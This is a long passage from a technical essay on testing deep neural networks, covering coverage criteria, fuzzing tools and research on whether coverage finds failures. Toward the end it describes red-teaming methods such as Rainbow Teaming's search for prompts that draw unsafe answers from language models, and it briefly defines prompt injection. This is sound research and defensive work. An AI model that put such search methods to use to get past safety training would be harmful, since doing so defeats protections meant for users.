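In the two-neuron network, if the output counts as a separate layer, the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) give an NLC of 0.25. Adding (1, 1), which exposes the failure, raises NLC to 0.39, so a search guided by NLC would keep that input even though neuron coverage had already reached 100 per cent. But adding (5, 0) instead, a test that passes, raises NLC to 5.11, because NLC increases with the size and variety of outputs, whether or not they are wrong.

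Yuan and colleagues tested whether NLC reflects the variety of a test set by comparing 10,000 real test pictures with two artificial sets, which they assumed were less varied. The artificial sets contained 10,000 and 100,000 pictures, all made by adding random noise to just 100 of the real ones. In one network, the real pictures raised multisection coverage by 8.5 percentage points over the training data, while the 100,000 noisy copies raised it by 28.4. NLC ranked the sets in the expected order, rising by 1.03 for the real pictures, 0.47 for the larger artificial set and 0.05 for the smaller one. Most of the older criteria seemed to respond more to the number of pictures than to their variety.

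### What should a coverage criterion guarantee?

In January 2026, five researchers objected that NLC isn't a coverage criterion at all. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that any such criterion needs three properties. Adding tests should never lower the coverage, the order of the tests should not matter, and there should be a known upper bound so that a tester can tell when to stop. (This Kim is not the one who studied shared errors in language models. Two of the five had helped to create surprise coverage, so they had a rival criterion of their own.) The first property, monotonicity, has a simple formal version. If a test set Y contains every test in X, then

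f(X) ≤ f(Y)

where f is the coverage.

Adding tests can't lower edge coverage, because an edge stays covered once a test has taken it, but it can lower variance. In Kim and colleagues' example, two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the larger set includes both of the original tests.

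Yuan and colleagues knew that variance could fall, so they updated NLC only when a new input raised it, and ignored the input otherwise. But this means the same tests can give different scores when run in a different order. If the outputs of +10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100 and the procedure ignores +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

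Kim and colleagues measured this effect on three real networks by running each test set in 20 random orders. For small photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84 and 4.22 per cent below the highest, depending on the network. For larger photographs, the gap was between 7.46 and 10.42 per cent. These are the extremes of 20 runs, so two typical runs would differ by less. But a developer who changed a test set and saw NLC fall by 5 per cent couldn't be sure the change had caused the fall.

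NLC also has no upper bound. Yuan and colleagues accept this because nobody can yet eliminate a network's mistakes, and they advise developers to maximize NLC. Kim and colleagues agree that maximizing it could help a program that generates tests, but object that it doesn't help a developer decide when to stop testing. Surprise coverage avoids this problem by setting a maximum and dividing the range into buckets, but developers then have two more settings to choose.

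Adding the layers together causes another problem. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total, so NLC was almost entirely a measure of that layer. NLC also depends on the scale of a layer's outputs, because multiplying them by 10 multiplies their variances and covariances by 100. In a ReLU network, one can do this and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing the network's answers. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have very different NLC scores for the same tests. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately, although one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, leaving no clear overall ranking.

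They also suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume over which the outputs spread. Unlike the sum, the determinant can distinguish a layer in which neuron 1 varies with neuron 2 and neuron 2 with neuron 3 from one in which only neurons 1 and 3 vary together. But they admit that this wouldn't fix the three basic problems. It would also create a new one, because the determinant is zero if even one neuron has the same output for every test, however varied the others are.

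Their objection to the experiment with noisy pictures is less convincing. They argue that pictures which look like copies to a person may still vary in how the network processes them. As evidence, they show that the average activation pattern for 100 well-chosen pictures with added noise stays close to that of the full test set. But two sets can have similar averages even if one has far less variety.

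A measure can be continuous without breaking the rule about adding tests. For instance, the distance between a neuron's lowest and highest outputs is 20 in the variance example and stays at 20 when the extra tests are added, in any order. Kim and colleagues think that such measures, extended to many neurons as a volume, might work, though they could be hard to compute and interpret.

For now they prefer criteria with a fixed list of items to cover, which automatically have all three properties and which they consider easier for developers to understand. Neuron coverage has all three, but two passing tests reached its maximum on a network that is nearly always wrong. Its list is also harder to use than a list of code lines. A programmer who sees that no test has run line 4 of `unit_price` can read the line and write a test with a member in it. A tester who learns that no picture has activated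 a certain neuron can have a program search for one that does, but can't tell from the neuron's number what such a picture would show or whether one exists. When Pei and colleagues measured how long DeepXplore took to reach 100 per cent neuron coverage, they left out the fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer before it, because some neurons there were very hard to activate.

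## Does higher neuron coverage find more failures?

Pei and colleagues gave DeepXplore two goals, making networks disagree and activating new neurons, so they could switch the second goal off to see what it contributed. They ran the tool three times on networks that read handwritten digits, starting from 2,000 pictures each time. Each cell shows the result without the coverage goal, then with it:

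| Run | Neuron coverage | Disagreements found | Average change to a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

The last column adds up how much each pixel changed from its value in the seed. Pei and colleagues call this diversity and conclude that even a small rise in coverage makes tests much more diverse. The number of disagreements fell by 10 to 14 per cent, but they don't consider this a problem because many disagreements have the same cause. However, their measure compares each picture with its own seed, not with the other tests, so a search that made the same large change to every picture would score well. The experiment therefore shows that pursuing coverage led to larger changes and fewer disagreements, but not whether the tests became more varied.

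DeepTest also aimed for higher coverage, using what *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes as a greedy search to find image changes that activated more neurons. A greedy search takes whichever step looks best at the time. The altered images caused thousands of steering failures. But fog can activate new neurons and also make a network fail without those neurons playing any part in the failure.

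Neuron coverage might measure how varied a set of tests is, it might rise when the tests include failures, and trying to raise it might help a search find more failures. These claims are easy to confuse, but any of them could be true without the others.

### Early doubts

Neuron coverage can reach its maximum after very few inputs. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) reached 100 per cent coverage on LeNet-1, a small digit reader, with two pictures, because most of its neurons output more than zero for almost any picture. They found many more failures after reaching full coverage. They also cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly full coverage.

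Sekhon and Fleming proposed a stricter criterion. It takes two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and requires the tests to produce all four on/off combinations of every pair among the three. On average across three digit-recognition networks, 550 generated images reached 98.5 per cent neuron coverage but only 31 per cent under the stricter criterion. The networks disagreed on 483 of those images. This is weak evidence for the criterion because the search also looked for disagreements, and the count could include images on which the networks already disagreed before the search changed them.

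Other early results have a similar problem. Most of them count adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers find these convenient because they already know the right answer. A picture of a seven with a few changed pixels is still a seven. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), adversarial examples occur throughout the space that the finer criteria divide up, while natural inputs are very sparse in it. If so, a tester can find adversarial examples without reaching any new part of that space. The paper argues that earlier tools probably found failures because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage.

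Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness, which is how much a network's input can change before its answer does. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods, and retrained a separate copy on the adversarial examples from each attack, for a total of 100 networks. They measured how much of each network the standard test images covered.

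Neuron coverage had a rank correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with one estimate of robustness, and no significant correlation with another. For this type of correlation, −0.2 means that if we pick two networks at random, the one with higher coverage is more robust only about 40 per cent of the time. Of the other criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and the correlation was weak and appeared in only one of the two sets of pictures.

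But this experiment compared networks, while a tester usually wants to compare sets of tests for one network. In another comparison, closer to that problem, Dong and colleagues checked whether the adversarial examples that raised coverage most also improved robustness most after retraining. They found no positive correlation for any coverage criterion. They point out that fixing a bug definitely improves a program, while retraining in effect produces a new model that could be quite different from the old one.

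### Searching for coverage or for failures

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether searching for higher neuron coverage finds more failures. They added a term that rewards coverage, much like the one in DeepXplore, to two well-known algorithms for making adversarial examples. In most of their experiments, higher coverage meant fewer failures, and the inputs were less natural. The networks' outputs were also more concentrated in a few classes, although the researchers had expected coverage to make the tests more varied.

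DeepXplore's results support this, since it found fewer disagreements between networks when its search included the coverage goal. When a search has two goals, progress on one often means less progress on the other.

Also in 2020, Yan, Tao and colleagues compared coverage-guided search with attacks that follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. The gradient attacks found more failures, and retraining on those failures improved robustness more. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison with a larger model and sharper images and confirmed the result.

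The replication also confirmed that retraining a network on the failures from gradient attacks did not fix the failures found by the coverage-guided search. This result supports using coverage, because it shows that the two searches find at least partly different weaknesses, so a tester who used only the stronger one would miss some.

### Test sets of the same size

Adding tests can raise coverage even if the new tests are no better than the old ones. Ma and colleagues showed that adversarial examples increase coverage, but they added the examples to an existing test set, which doubled its size. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of the adversarial examples from the effect of the larger test set. In a network that recognises objects in small photographs, 5,000 ordinary pictures gave a multisection coverage of 58.53 per cent. Adding 5,000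 adversarial examples raised this to 63.83 per cent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.50 per cent.

They then made hundreds of test sets of equal size, each with a different share of adversarial examples, and checked whether sets with a larger share had higher coverage. They used nine networks, including two that steer cars and one that recognises spoken words, and up to four kinds of attack on each, for a total of 29 combinations. Multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation (0.4 or more) with the share of adversarial examples in only one combination, and a negative correlation in 13. Strong neuron activation coverage did best of the five criteria that count neurons, reaching 0.4 in only five combinations.

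Surprise coverage, which measures distance from the training data, did much better. One version had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine networks, and for the steering networks it reached 0.99. This is the strongest evidence that any of these criteria can detect failures, but it depends on the maximum surprise that counts, which a tester has to guess. Chen and colleagues first set this maximum to the highest value among all their test inputs. When they lowered it to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08 for a digit reader under one attack, and from 0.71 to −0.86 for the network that recognises small photographs.

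Another experiment used test sets with no adversarial examples, so the only failures were the networks' ordinary mistakes. None of the 61 combinations of network and coverage criterion reached a correlation of 0.4. This is partly because random test sets from the same source all contain nearly the same share of mistakes, so there is little variation to correlate with coverage. Still, developers would like coverage to find ordinary mistakes too, and this experiment found no sign that it does.

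### Do failing texts raise a language model's coverage?

Most of the studies so far used small networks that process images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven criteria on language models that use the transformer design, as today's chatbots do. Its main results cover Google's BERT (110 million learned numbers) and T5 (220 million), and a version of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion). The models translated, summarised and did four classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing.

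A transformer calculates a separate set of neuron outputs for every token in a text. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's outputs over all the tokens, so each text gives one value per neuron. This keeps the measurement manageable, but a strong response to one word in a long text may barely change the neuron's average.

In their most informative experiment, the researchers started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two new sets of 5,000 by changing letters or words. The changes were similar in kind, but only those in the first set made the model give a wrong answer. For example, the answer stayed correct when "How" became "Htow" in a question, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the model classify two different questions as having the same meaning. They then added each set separately to the original texts and compared the rise in coverage.

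If coverage detects failures, the failing texts should raise it more than the harmless ones. The table gives the increases, in percentage points, for decoder-only models, which include LLaMA. Causality-aware coverage, a newer criterion, counts the connections between neurons where the tests show that one neuron affects the other.

| Criterion | Rise from harmless changes | Rise from failures |
|---|---|---|
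| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Boundary coverage rises by 22 points when the failures are added, but it rises almost as much for misspellings that the model handles correctly. Odd spellings push neurons beyond the range seen in training whether or not the answer is wrong. Without the harmless texts for comparison, boundary coverage would look like an excellent failure detector.

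Averaged over all the models and criteria, the failing texts raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than the harmless ones (the paper also gives this figure as 0.28). Some individual gaps were larger. With a threshold of 0.75, failing texts raised neuron coverage in the decoder-only models by more than twice as much as harmless ones did. In the other two types of model, failing texts raised the same criterion by 2.6 and 3.0 points, compared with 2.4 and 2.8 for harmless ones.

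Chance alone doesn't explain these differences. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five samples of the texts, and in 16 of the 33 combinations of model type and criterion setting, the failures raised coverage significantly more. So failures do affect coverage, but the effect is usually too small for a tester to use. A tester who saw coverage rise after adding a batch of unlabelled texts could not tell whether the batch contained failures or just typing errors.

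In BERT, correctly classified texts were often enough to bring neuron coverage to or near its maximum. With a threshold of 0.25, 5,000 of these texts brought coverage to 1.000, so a tester who stopped at full coverage would have seen no failures. With a threshold of 0.5, the same texts brought it to 0.999.

NLC, the criterion based on variance, instead fell when the researchers added either set. The version of NLC that skips any text that would lower the score sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and showed no significant difference between failures and harmless changes in any type of model.

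### Coverage as a measure of variety

Ren and colleagues got better results when they used coverage to measure variety. They compared the 5,000 original texts with two sets made mostly of slightly altered copies, one of the same size and one larger, as Yuan and colleagues had done with pictures. If coverage measures variety, the originals should score highest and the smaller altered set lowest. For BERT, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 clearly produced that order, with scores of 0.830 for the originals, 0.746 for the larger altered set and 0.657 for the smaller one.

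The ranking was as expected in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion setting for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarising. Most exceptions involved NLC or a neuron coverage threshold so low that scores were already close to their maximum.

Kim and colleagues question the assumption behind this ranking, but the assumption seems reasonable here. Boundary coverage correctly ranked the unaltered originals above the copies, even though the copies contained thousands of small alterations, which raise boundary coverage by themselves.

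Another experiment tested whether coverage reflects the balance between categories. It compared three sets: 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two categories. For BERT, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 was 0.590 for the first set, 0.675 for the second, and 0.830 for the third. Coverage ranked the three sets correctly in 30 of 33 combinations.

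This could help a team with many unlabelled texts that can label only some of them, which is one of the uses Ren and colleagues suggest. A team that already has labels can count the categories. The experiments also don't compare coverage with simpler measures of variety, such as how many different words the texts contain, so they don't show that looking inside the model is worth the extra effort.

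### Coverage as a guide

Ren and colleagues also built a fuzzer for text that works much like AFL, but with neuron-based criteria in place of edge coverage. It starts from 1,000 seeds and mutates them by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. They stopped each search after 10,000 new texts and counted the adversarial examples:

| Guidance | Adversarial examples in 10,000 texts |
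|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Any of the three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more failures than random mutation, which could easily be chance. Using all three criteria found 456 more, an increase of 29 per cent and a gain of 4.56 percentage points. (The paper's introduction puts the gain at 3.35 per cent, but the results match 4.56.) For translation and summarising, the researchers measured how far the mutations lowered BLEU, a score for how closely a model's text matches a reference text. Random mutation lowered it by 7.11 per cent, and mutation guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65 per cent.

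Coverage may not account for all of this gain. The guided search mutates the texts it has kept, so changes accumulate, while the random search is described as mutating the original seeds. A text with several changes is more likely to make a model fail than a text with one, whatever the reason for keeping it. Unusual texts easily raise boundary coverage, so a search guided by it keeps many texts to mutate further. Neuron coverage soon nears its maximum, so a search guided by it keeps few. A fairer comparison would include a search that kept the same number of texts at random.

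Making several changes to the same input also makes the oracle less reliable. After several synonym swaps, a text may have a different meaning, so a different answer may be correct.

The guided search also had more computing time. Measuring all three criteria took about four and a half minutes in the classification experiment and more than two hours in translation and summarising. A random search could have used that time to try more texts.

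The gain that Ren and colleagues found over random mutation doesn't contradict the studies in which coverage made a search worse, because those studies used stronger baselines. Harel-Canada and colleagues added coverage to algorithms that already aimed at wrong answers, and Yan, Tao and colleagues compared it with attacks that did the same. Together, the results suggest that coverage can improve a search that has no other guidance, but is a poor substitute for direct guidance towards failures.

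### Which failures do the studies count?

Nearly all this evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are only one kind of failure. They lie very close to inputs that the model handles correctly, so a criterion that measures variety is unlikely to favour them. Coverage might be better suited to finding failures on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as cyclists at night in the rain. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary mistakes, but their random test sets were too alike to settle the question. A better test would deliberately leave some kinds of input out of the test set and check whether a search for higher coverage recovered them.

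Language models also fail in ways that misspelled words don't represent, such as inventing facts. Ren and colleagues leave the important case of prompt injection to future work. In this attack, someone adds instructions to a model's input to make it do something its user didn't want. Those instructions are meaningful sentences, so they may affect the model's neurons quite differently from a typing error.

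None of these studies tested a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The largest model Ren and colleagues used dates from 2023 and has 7 billion parameters (learned numbers). Their results were similar for models from 110 million parameters up to that size, which is some reason to expect the same from larger models. But measuring coverage requires access to a model's neurons, so if a model's weights are secret, only the company that owns it can check. Measuring coverage also takes more computation as models grow, and Ren and colleagues suggest that testers of very large models will have to measure only a representative part of the network.

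## What can guide a search through a model's inputs instead?

A fuzzer needs a rule for which inputs to keep, and neuron coverage is only one candidate. The other parts of the fuzzing loop are fairly easy to adapt to models. Seeds can come from a test set. A mutation can add noise to a picture or reword a prompt. The oracle can be a second model, a metamorphic relation or a language model acting as a judge.

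Useful feedback is harder to find for a model. Guo and colleagues point out that coverage-guided testing assumes a wider search of a model's behaviour is more likely to uncover errors. But AFL's success with the byte-by-byte "FUZZ" check depended more specifically on coverage rising before the crash. A search through a model's inputs needs a signal that also rises before a failure, and a person or a program has to decide what that signal measures.

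### Activations far from all earlier ones

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, rebuilt AFL's loop for neural networks. Their tool mutates pictures by adding random noise, and text by deleting, adding or replacing one character at a time. For each input it records the activation vector, the list of outputs from a chosen set of neurons. Hardly any two inputs produce exactly the same vector, so a fuzzer that kept every new one would keep nearly everything. TensorFuzz keeps an input x only if

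‖a(x) − a(y)‖ > L for every input y kept so far

where a(x) is the activation vector for x, the bars denote straight-line distance, and L is a number the tester chooses. In practice the tool only has to look up the nearest stored vector, since the others are farther away.

The two-neuron network passes the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) but adds its inputs when it should return the larger one. If L is 0.5, TensorFuzz discards (1.2, 0), which is only 0.2 from the first test. It keeps (1, 1), which is 1 away from both tests and exposes the fault. It also keeps (5, 0), which is farther from both tests but doesn't expose the fault.

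Odena and Goodfellow first looked for numerical errors. They trained a network to read digits, using a loss function (the formula for the error that training tries to reduce) that they had deliberately written badly. The network reached 98 per cent accuracy, and no picture in the dataset made it produce "not a number", the marker for a calculation with no meaningful result. TensorFuzz found a picture that did so in all ten runs. A random search tried 100,000 samples from each of ten starting points and found none. A gradient would not have helped much either, because nobody can measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number". Searching for novel outputs probably worked because such errors tend to occur when a network's outputs are extreme, and extreme outputs are far from earlier ones.

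They also compared a digit reader with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 test pictures. TensorFuzz found nearby disagreements for about 70 per cent of its starting pictures, while random search found none with the same number of mutations. The fuzzer could change each pixel by up to 0.4, which is quite heavy noise if pixels run from 0 to 1. It also mutates already mutated pictures, so part of its lead may come from accumulated changes rather than the distance rule.

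In a third test, on a small language model trained on Shakespeare, 24 hours of fuzzing produced six of ten forbidden words, while random search produced one. In a later version of the paper, Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019) report broken loss functions in popular GitHub projects, which are better evidence than a fault the researchers planted themselves.

TensorFuzz usually mutates the inputs it has kept most recently. *DeepHunter* (2019), another fuzzing tool, found more defects than TensorFuzz, and more varied ones. Its experiments suggest that choosing diverse inputs to mutate matters more than choosing recent ones.

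Training produces the dimensions of this search, so no person has to name them. The tester chooses only which neurons to record and the distance L. But a new activation vector is as hard to interpret as a neuron's number. There is also little reason to expect the distance between activation vectors to grow as the search gets closer to an ordinary wrong label.

### Uncertain answers

A classifier's output probabilities give a more direct sign of trouble. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, score a test input t by

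ξ(t) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where the p's are the probabilities that the network gives to the n possible classes. This is the chance that two labels drawn at random according to those probabilities would differ. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, it is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, the highest possible with two classes. For 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The first input is more likely to be a mistake, so a person should label it first.

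Feng and colleagues used the score to sort inputs they already had. For comparison, they also sorted the inputs by coverage criteria, choosing at each step the test that added the most new coverage. The table shows the results for 10,000 ordinary pictures and a small digit-reading network. A value of 1 means every misread picture came first, 0 means they all came last, and a random order would average about 0.5.

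| How the tests were ordered | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.984 | 0.45 seconds |
| Surprise coverage (faster version) | 0.658 | 9 seconds |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 0.638 | 2 seconds |
| Multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 0.599 | over 9 hours |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.384 | 4 seconds |
| Top-1 coverage | 0.023 | 11 seconds |

The last score is suspicious because top-1 coverage reached its maximum after 86 pictures and could not rank the other 9,914. A random order for those should have brought the score close to 0.5. The comparison is still one-sided without that row. Adding adversarial examples to the pictures raised DeepGini's score to 0.991 and lowered surprise coverage's score to about 0.5.

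DeepGini's score can guide a search because, unlike neuron coverage, it rises before the network's answer changes. Suppose mutations push a picture towards the wrong one of two classes. As the probability of the right class falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the score climbs from 0.18 to 0.5. It then falls back to 0.18 as the probability drops to 0.1. A search guided by DeepGini therefore moves towards the border between classes and away from confident mistakes. If a network has never seen a cyclist at night and is 99 per cent sure that a picture of one shows an empty road, DeepGini puts that picture near the end of the queue.

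Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, object that a score based only on the final layer ignores what happens inside the network. They make a harmless change to each input, such as a slight rotation or blur, and add up how much the outputs of the most sensitive neurons shift:

S(x) = Σᵢ |Nᵢ(x) − Nᵢ(x′)|

Here Nᵢ(x) is the output of neuron i for the original input and Nᵢ(x′) is its output for the changed one. This is close to a metamorphic test, except that it measures a shift inside the network and does not require the answer to change. When they selected the top 5 per cent of a set of altered digit pictures, the network had misread 81.8 per cent of the selection, which they reported as 20 per cent above the alternatives, including DeepGini. A network could still be confidently and stably wrong, in which case neither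 score would reveal the mistake.

### Maps of the input

Sorting by uncertainty can also put hundreds of near-identical failures at the top of the list. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, keep the failures varied by placing them on a map. For handwritten digits, one axis could be how bold the writing is and the other how many breaks there are in the line. Each cell of the map holds one picture, the one that has come closest to fooling the network. The search repeats four steps:

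1. Pick a filled cell at random and take its picture.
2. Bend the digit's outline slightly.
3. Measure the new picture's boldness and breaks to find its cell.
4. Keep the new picture if that cell is empty or if the new picture is closer to a failure than the one already there.

Closeness to failure is the network's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any other. If a five scores 0.60 as a five and 0.30 as a three, the difference is 0.30. If changing the outline moves those scores to 0.46 and 0.44, the difference falls to 0.02, and the search keeps the new picture even though the network still classifies it correctly. A negative difference means the network has misclassified the picture. This measure works like DeepGini for inputs near the border between two digits, but it keeps falling after the search crosses that border.

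DeepHyperion represents each digit as a set of curves and moves their control points instead of changing pixels directly, so the result usually still looks like handwriting. It alters roads for a simulated self-driving car in the same way. For roads, closeness to failure is the distance left before the car leaves its lane, which is a much better oracle than most because a simulator can measure it exactly. For digits, the oracle is the seed's label, which assumes that the altered image still shows the same digit.

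Somebody has to choose the axes. Three of the researchers looked at 30 pictures, wrote down the features that seemed to matter and rated each picture on a five-point scale. They then looked for a measurement that a program could make and that matched people's ratings on a larger set:

| Feature | What the program measures | Ratings within one step of each other | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
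| Boldness | Number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity | Distances between sections of the line | 100% | 0.90 |
| Rotation | Slope of a line fitted through the digit | – | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |

Nobody listed rotation at first. The researchers added it at a meeting after the first round of ratings, so it has no figure for agreement. They dropped smoothness because people disagreed about it and no measurement matched their ratings.

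In an hour, DeepHyperion produced between about 1,160 and 7,290 misread fives, depending on the pair of axes. DLFuzz, which changes pixels and aims for neuron coverage, produced 111. DeepHyperion's failures also filled more than 100 cells of the map for each pair of axes. The comparison favours DeepHyperion somewhat, because the other tools did not try to fill this map, and thousands of misread fives may share a few causes. But the map, unlike neuron coverage, shows developers which kinds of fives the model misreads. If it misreads most of the thin, tilted ones, a developer can collect more of them for training.

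A full map still isn't evidence that the tests are complete. If the team had never held that meeting, the map would have had no axis for rotation, and its cells could all have been full of upright digits. The tester can see from an empty cell that no test has reached a known combination, but nothing on the map shows that an axis is missing. As with the forgotten empty order, a tester who doesn't think of a feature draws no axis for it. Adding every feature anyone can name soon stops helping, because each new axis multiplies the number of cells. Two axes with 25 steps each give 625 cells, and four give 390,625.

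### Dimensions that nobody had to name

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses a neural network called a variational autoencoder to find the axes. Its encoder compresses each picture into a few numbers, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of the picture from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes each number to follow a bell curve, so that small changes in the numbers correspond to small changes in the picture.

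They illustrate this with a set of simple shapes in pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. The encoder reduced the 4,096 pixels to six numbers. Changing five of them one at a time moved the shape sideways, moved it up or down, resized it, rotated it or changed its type. The sixth had no effect, so they ignored it. The network had learned this without labels for position, size or rotation. But the dataset was built from exactly five independent features, and real photographs can't be described so simply.

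To measure coverage, the method first discards pictures that look too unlike the training data. An autoencoder turns each remaining picture into a list of numbers. The method divides each number's possible values into ranges and counts how many combinations of ranges the tests cover. Five numbers with four ranges each have 1,024 full combinations. If the tests only need to cover every combination for each pair of numbers, the total falls to 160 (10 pairs with 16 combinations each), and each picture covers 10 of them. Software testers use the same shortcut for ordinary settings. Nobody could write down a list of parameters for a photograph, so the autoencoder supplies one.

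Dola and colleagues report that test sets with more of these combinations also contained more inputs that exposed faults. But like other coverage counts, this one rises for any new combination, whether or not the model handles the input correctly, and it doesn't measure closeness to failure as DeepHyperion does. The learned numbers are also hard to interpret. Dola and colleagues note that there is no accurate method yet for identifying the features in them, so a person has to look at generated pictures and guess.

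The larger problem is that an autoencoder learns the dimensions from the training pictures, so it can recover a feature that people failed to name but not one that is missing from those pictures. If no training picture shows a cyclist in the rain at night, the filter may even reject such pictures as unrealistic. *TEASMA* (2023) similarly notes that the measure applies only to inputs that resemble the training data, while neuron-based criteria also respond to inputs that don't. The learned space can offer new combinations of familiar features. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) generate pictures from rare regions of the space and report that these expose faults more effectively than earlier methods do.

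### An archive of bad behaviour

A prompt has no boldness or slope, so researchers who test language models have mostly used categories described in words as the dimensions of their maps. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of search as DeepHyperion to look for prompts that make a model give unsafe answers. The rows of their archive are ten kinds of risk, such as criminal planning or self-harm, and the columns are ten styles of prompt, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

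At each step, the tool takes a prompt from one cell and chooses another cell as the target, favouring cells whose prompts work badly. One language model rewrites the prompt to suit the target cell. The model under test answers it, and another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that produced the more unsafe answer stays in the cell. The judge compares each pair several times with the order swapped, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first.

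After 2,000 steps, about 92 per cent of the archived prompts drew unsafe answers from small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98 per cent did so from two other small models. All of these models are now old, and the percentages don't measure how often users would see an unsafe answer, since the archive keeps only the most effective prompts. A more useful result is that the tool did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or mutated prompts only within their own cells. A prompt that works in one cell is evidently a good starting point for neighbouring cells, much as "FAAA" was for "FUAA".

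The judge determines whether the signal rises before a failure. A judge that compares two answers can score a partial lapse above a firm refusal, but it can't guide the search when both answers are equally firm refusals. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) argues more generally that a verdict on the finished answer carries little information about how close an unsuccessful prompt came to causing a failure.

The judge's verdicts are also uncertain. Samvelyan and colleagues had people and models classify 100 answers as safe or unsafe. People agreed with one another on 83 per cent, and GPT-4's labels matched people's on 81 per cent. GPT-4 was therefore about as reliable as a person, but disagreement on nearly one answer in five makes the gap between 92 and 98 per cent hard to interpret. An intensive search may also find prompts that lead to safe answers the judge wrongly marks as unsafe. To guard against this,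 Samvelyan and colleagues measured success with different models from the one that judged answers during the search.

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance. If nobody puts flattery on the list of risks, the search can fill all 100 cells without revealing that a model agrees with whatever its users believe. Later versions change much else about the method but still fix the categories in advance. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell instead of one. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) has a language model assign each prompt to a cell after the prompt is written, which adds a second judge that can make mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues had avoided this by choosing the cell first, although they then had to trust that the rewritten prompt belonged there. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026)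 labels its cells by the prompt's strategy and the way its text is encoded, which narrows the search space but gives results that people can sort and understand.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) searches for wrong solutions that still get good marks from models that grade the steps of a written solution. Its archive has 25 cells, covering five kinds of edit at five strengths each. One kind pads a wrong answer with plausible-looking checks. The paper states that these cells do not cover the space of possible solutions, so the share of cells with a successful attack describes only the listed edits.

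### Features inside a language model

Since 2023, sparse autoencoders have given researchers a new possible source of dimensions that nobody has to think up. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. It is a small network that rebuilds the activations of one layer from a long list of features, with a penalty that keeps nearly all the features at zero for any one token. In the earlier example, where the same two neurons responded to cats, dogs and foxes, a sparse autoencoder would ideally have one feature for each animal, so a test with a cat would leave the dog and fox features visibly uncovered.

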